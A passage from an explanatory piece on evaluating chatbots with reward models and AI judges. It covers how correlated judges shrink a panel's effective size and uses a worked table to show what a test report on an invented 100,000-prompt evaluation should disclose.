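*RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations among 13 judges of 0.49 on two HelpSteer datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. By the same reasoning, even a very large panel would be worth only about 2.0 judges on HelpSteer and 1.4 on UltraFeedback. These figures may exaggerate the problem if the correlations are between the judges' scores rather than their errors, since good judges should give similar scores.

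### What a test report should state

Readers need to know how the team produced its scores and how much the result depends on them. This table shows what a report on the invented test of 100,000 prompts might include.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reward model and version | Example-RM 2.1, given the full prompt and answer |
| Training overlap | The new chatbot didn't train on Example-RM's scores, but the two share about half of their preference data |
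| Normalisation | For the win rate, new score minus old score, converted to a probability; for the failure search, raw scores |
| Threshold | The lowest-scoring 2% of answers, chosen before labelling began |
| Human sample | Win rate: 400 random pairs, judged by ordinary users. Failures: 200 low-scored answers and 200 others, labelled by chemists |
| Results and error bars | Win rate 61%, plus or minus 3.8 points. Failure rate 0.08%, with an upper limit of about 1.5% |

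The report should also give the reward model's uncorrected win rate, 68%, and the result from human labels alone, 63% plus or minus 4.7 points. Readers can then see how much the correction changed the result and how much precision it added. To interpret the failure search's rate of 0.08%, they also need the weights and the number of failures in each group, which was eight among the low-scored answers and none among the 200 others.

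Error bars normally cover only the uncertainty from labelling a sample of answers instead of all of them. They don't account for mistakes that most raters make, so researchers should report who the raters were, what instructions they had and how often they agreed.
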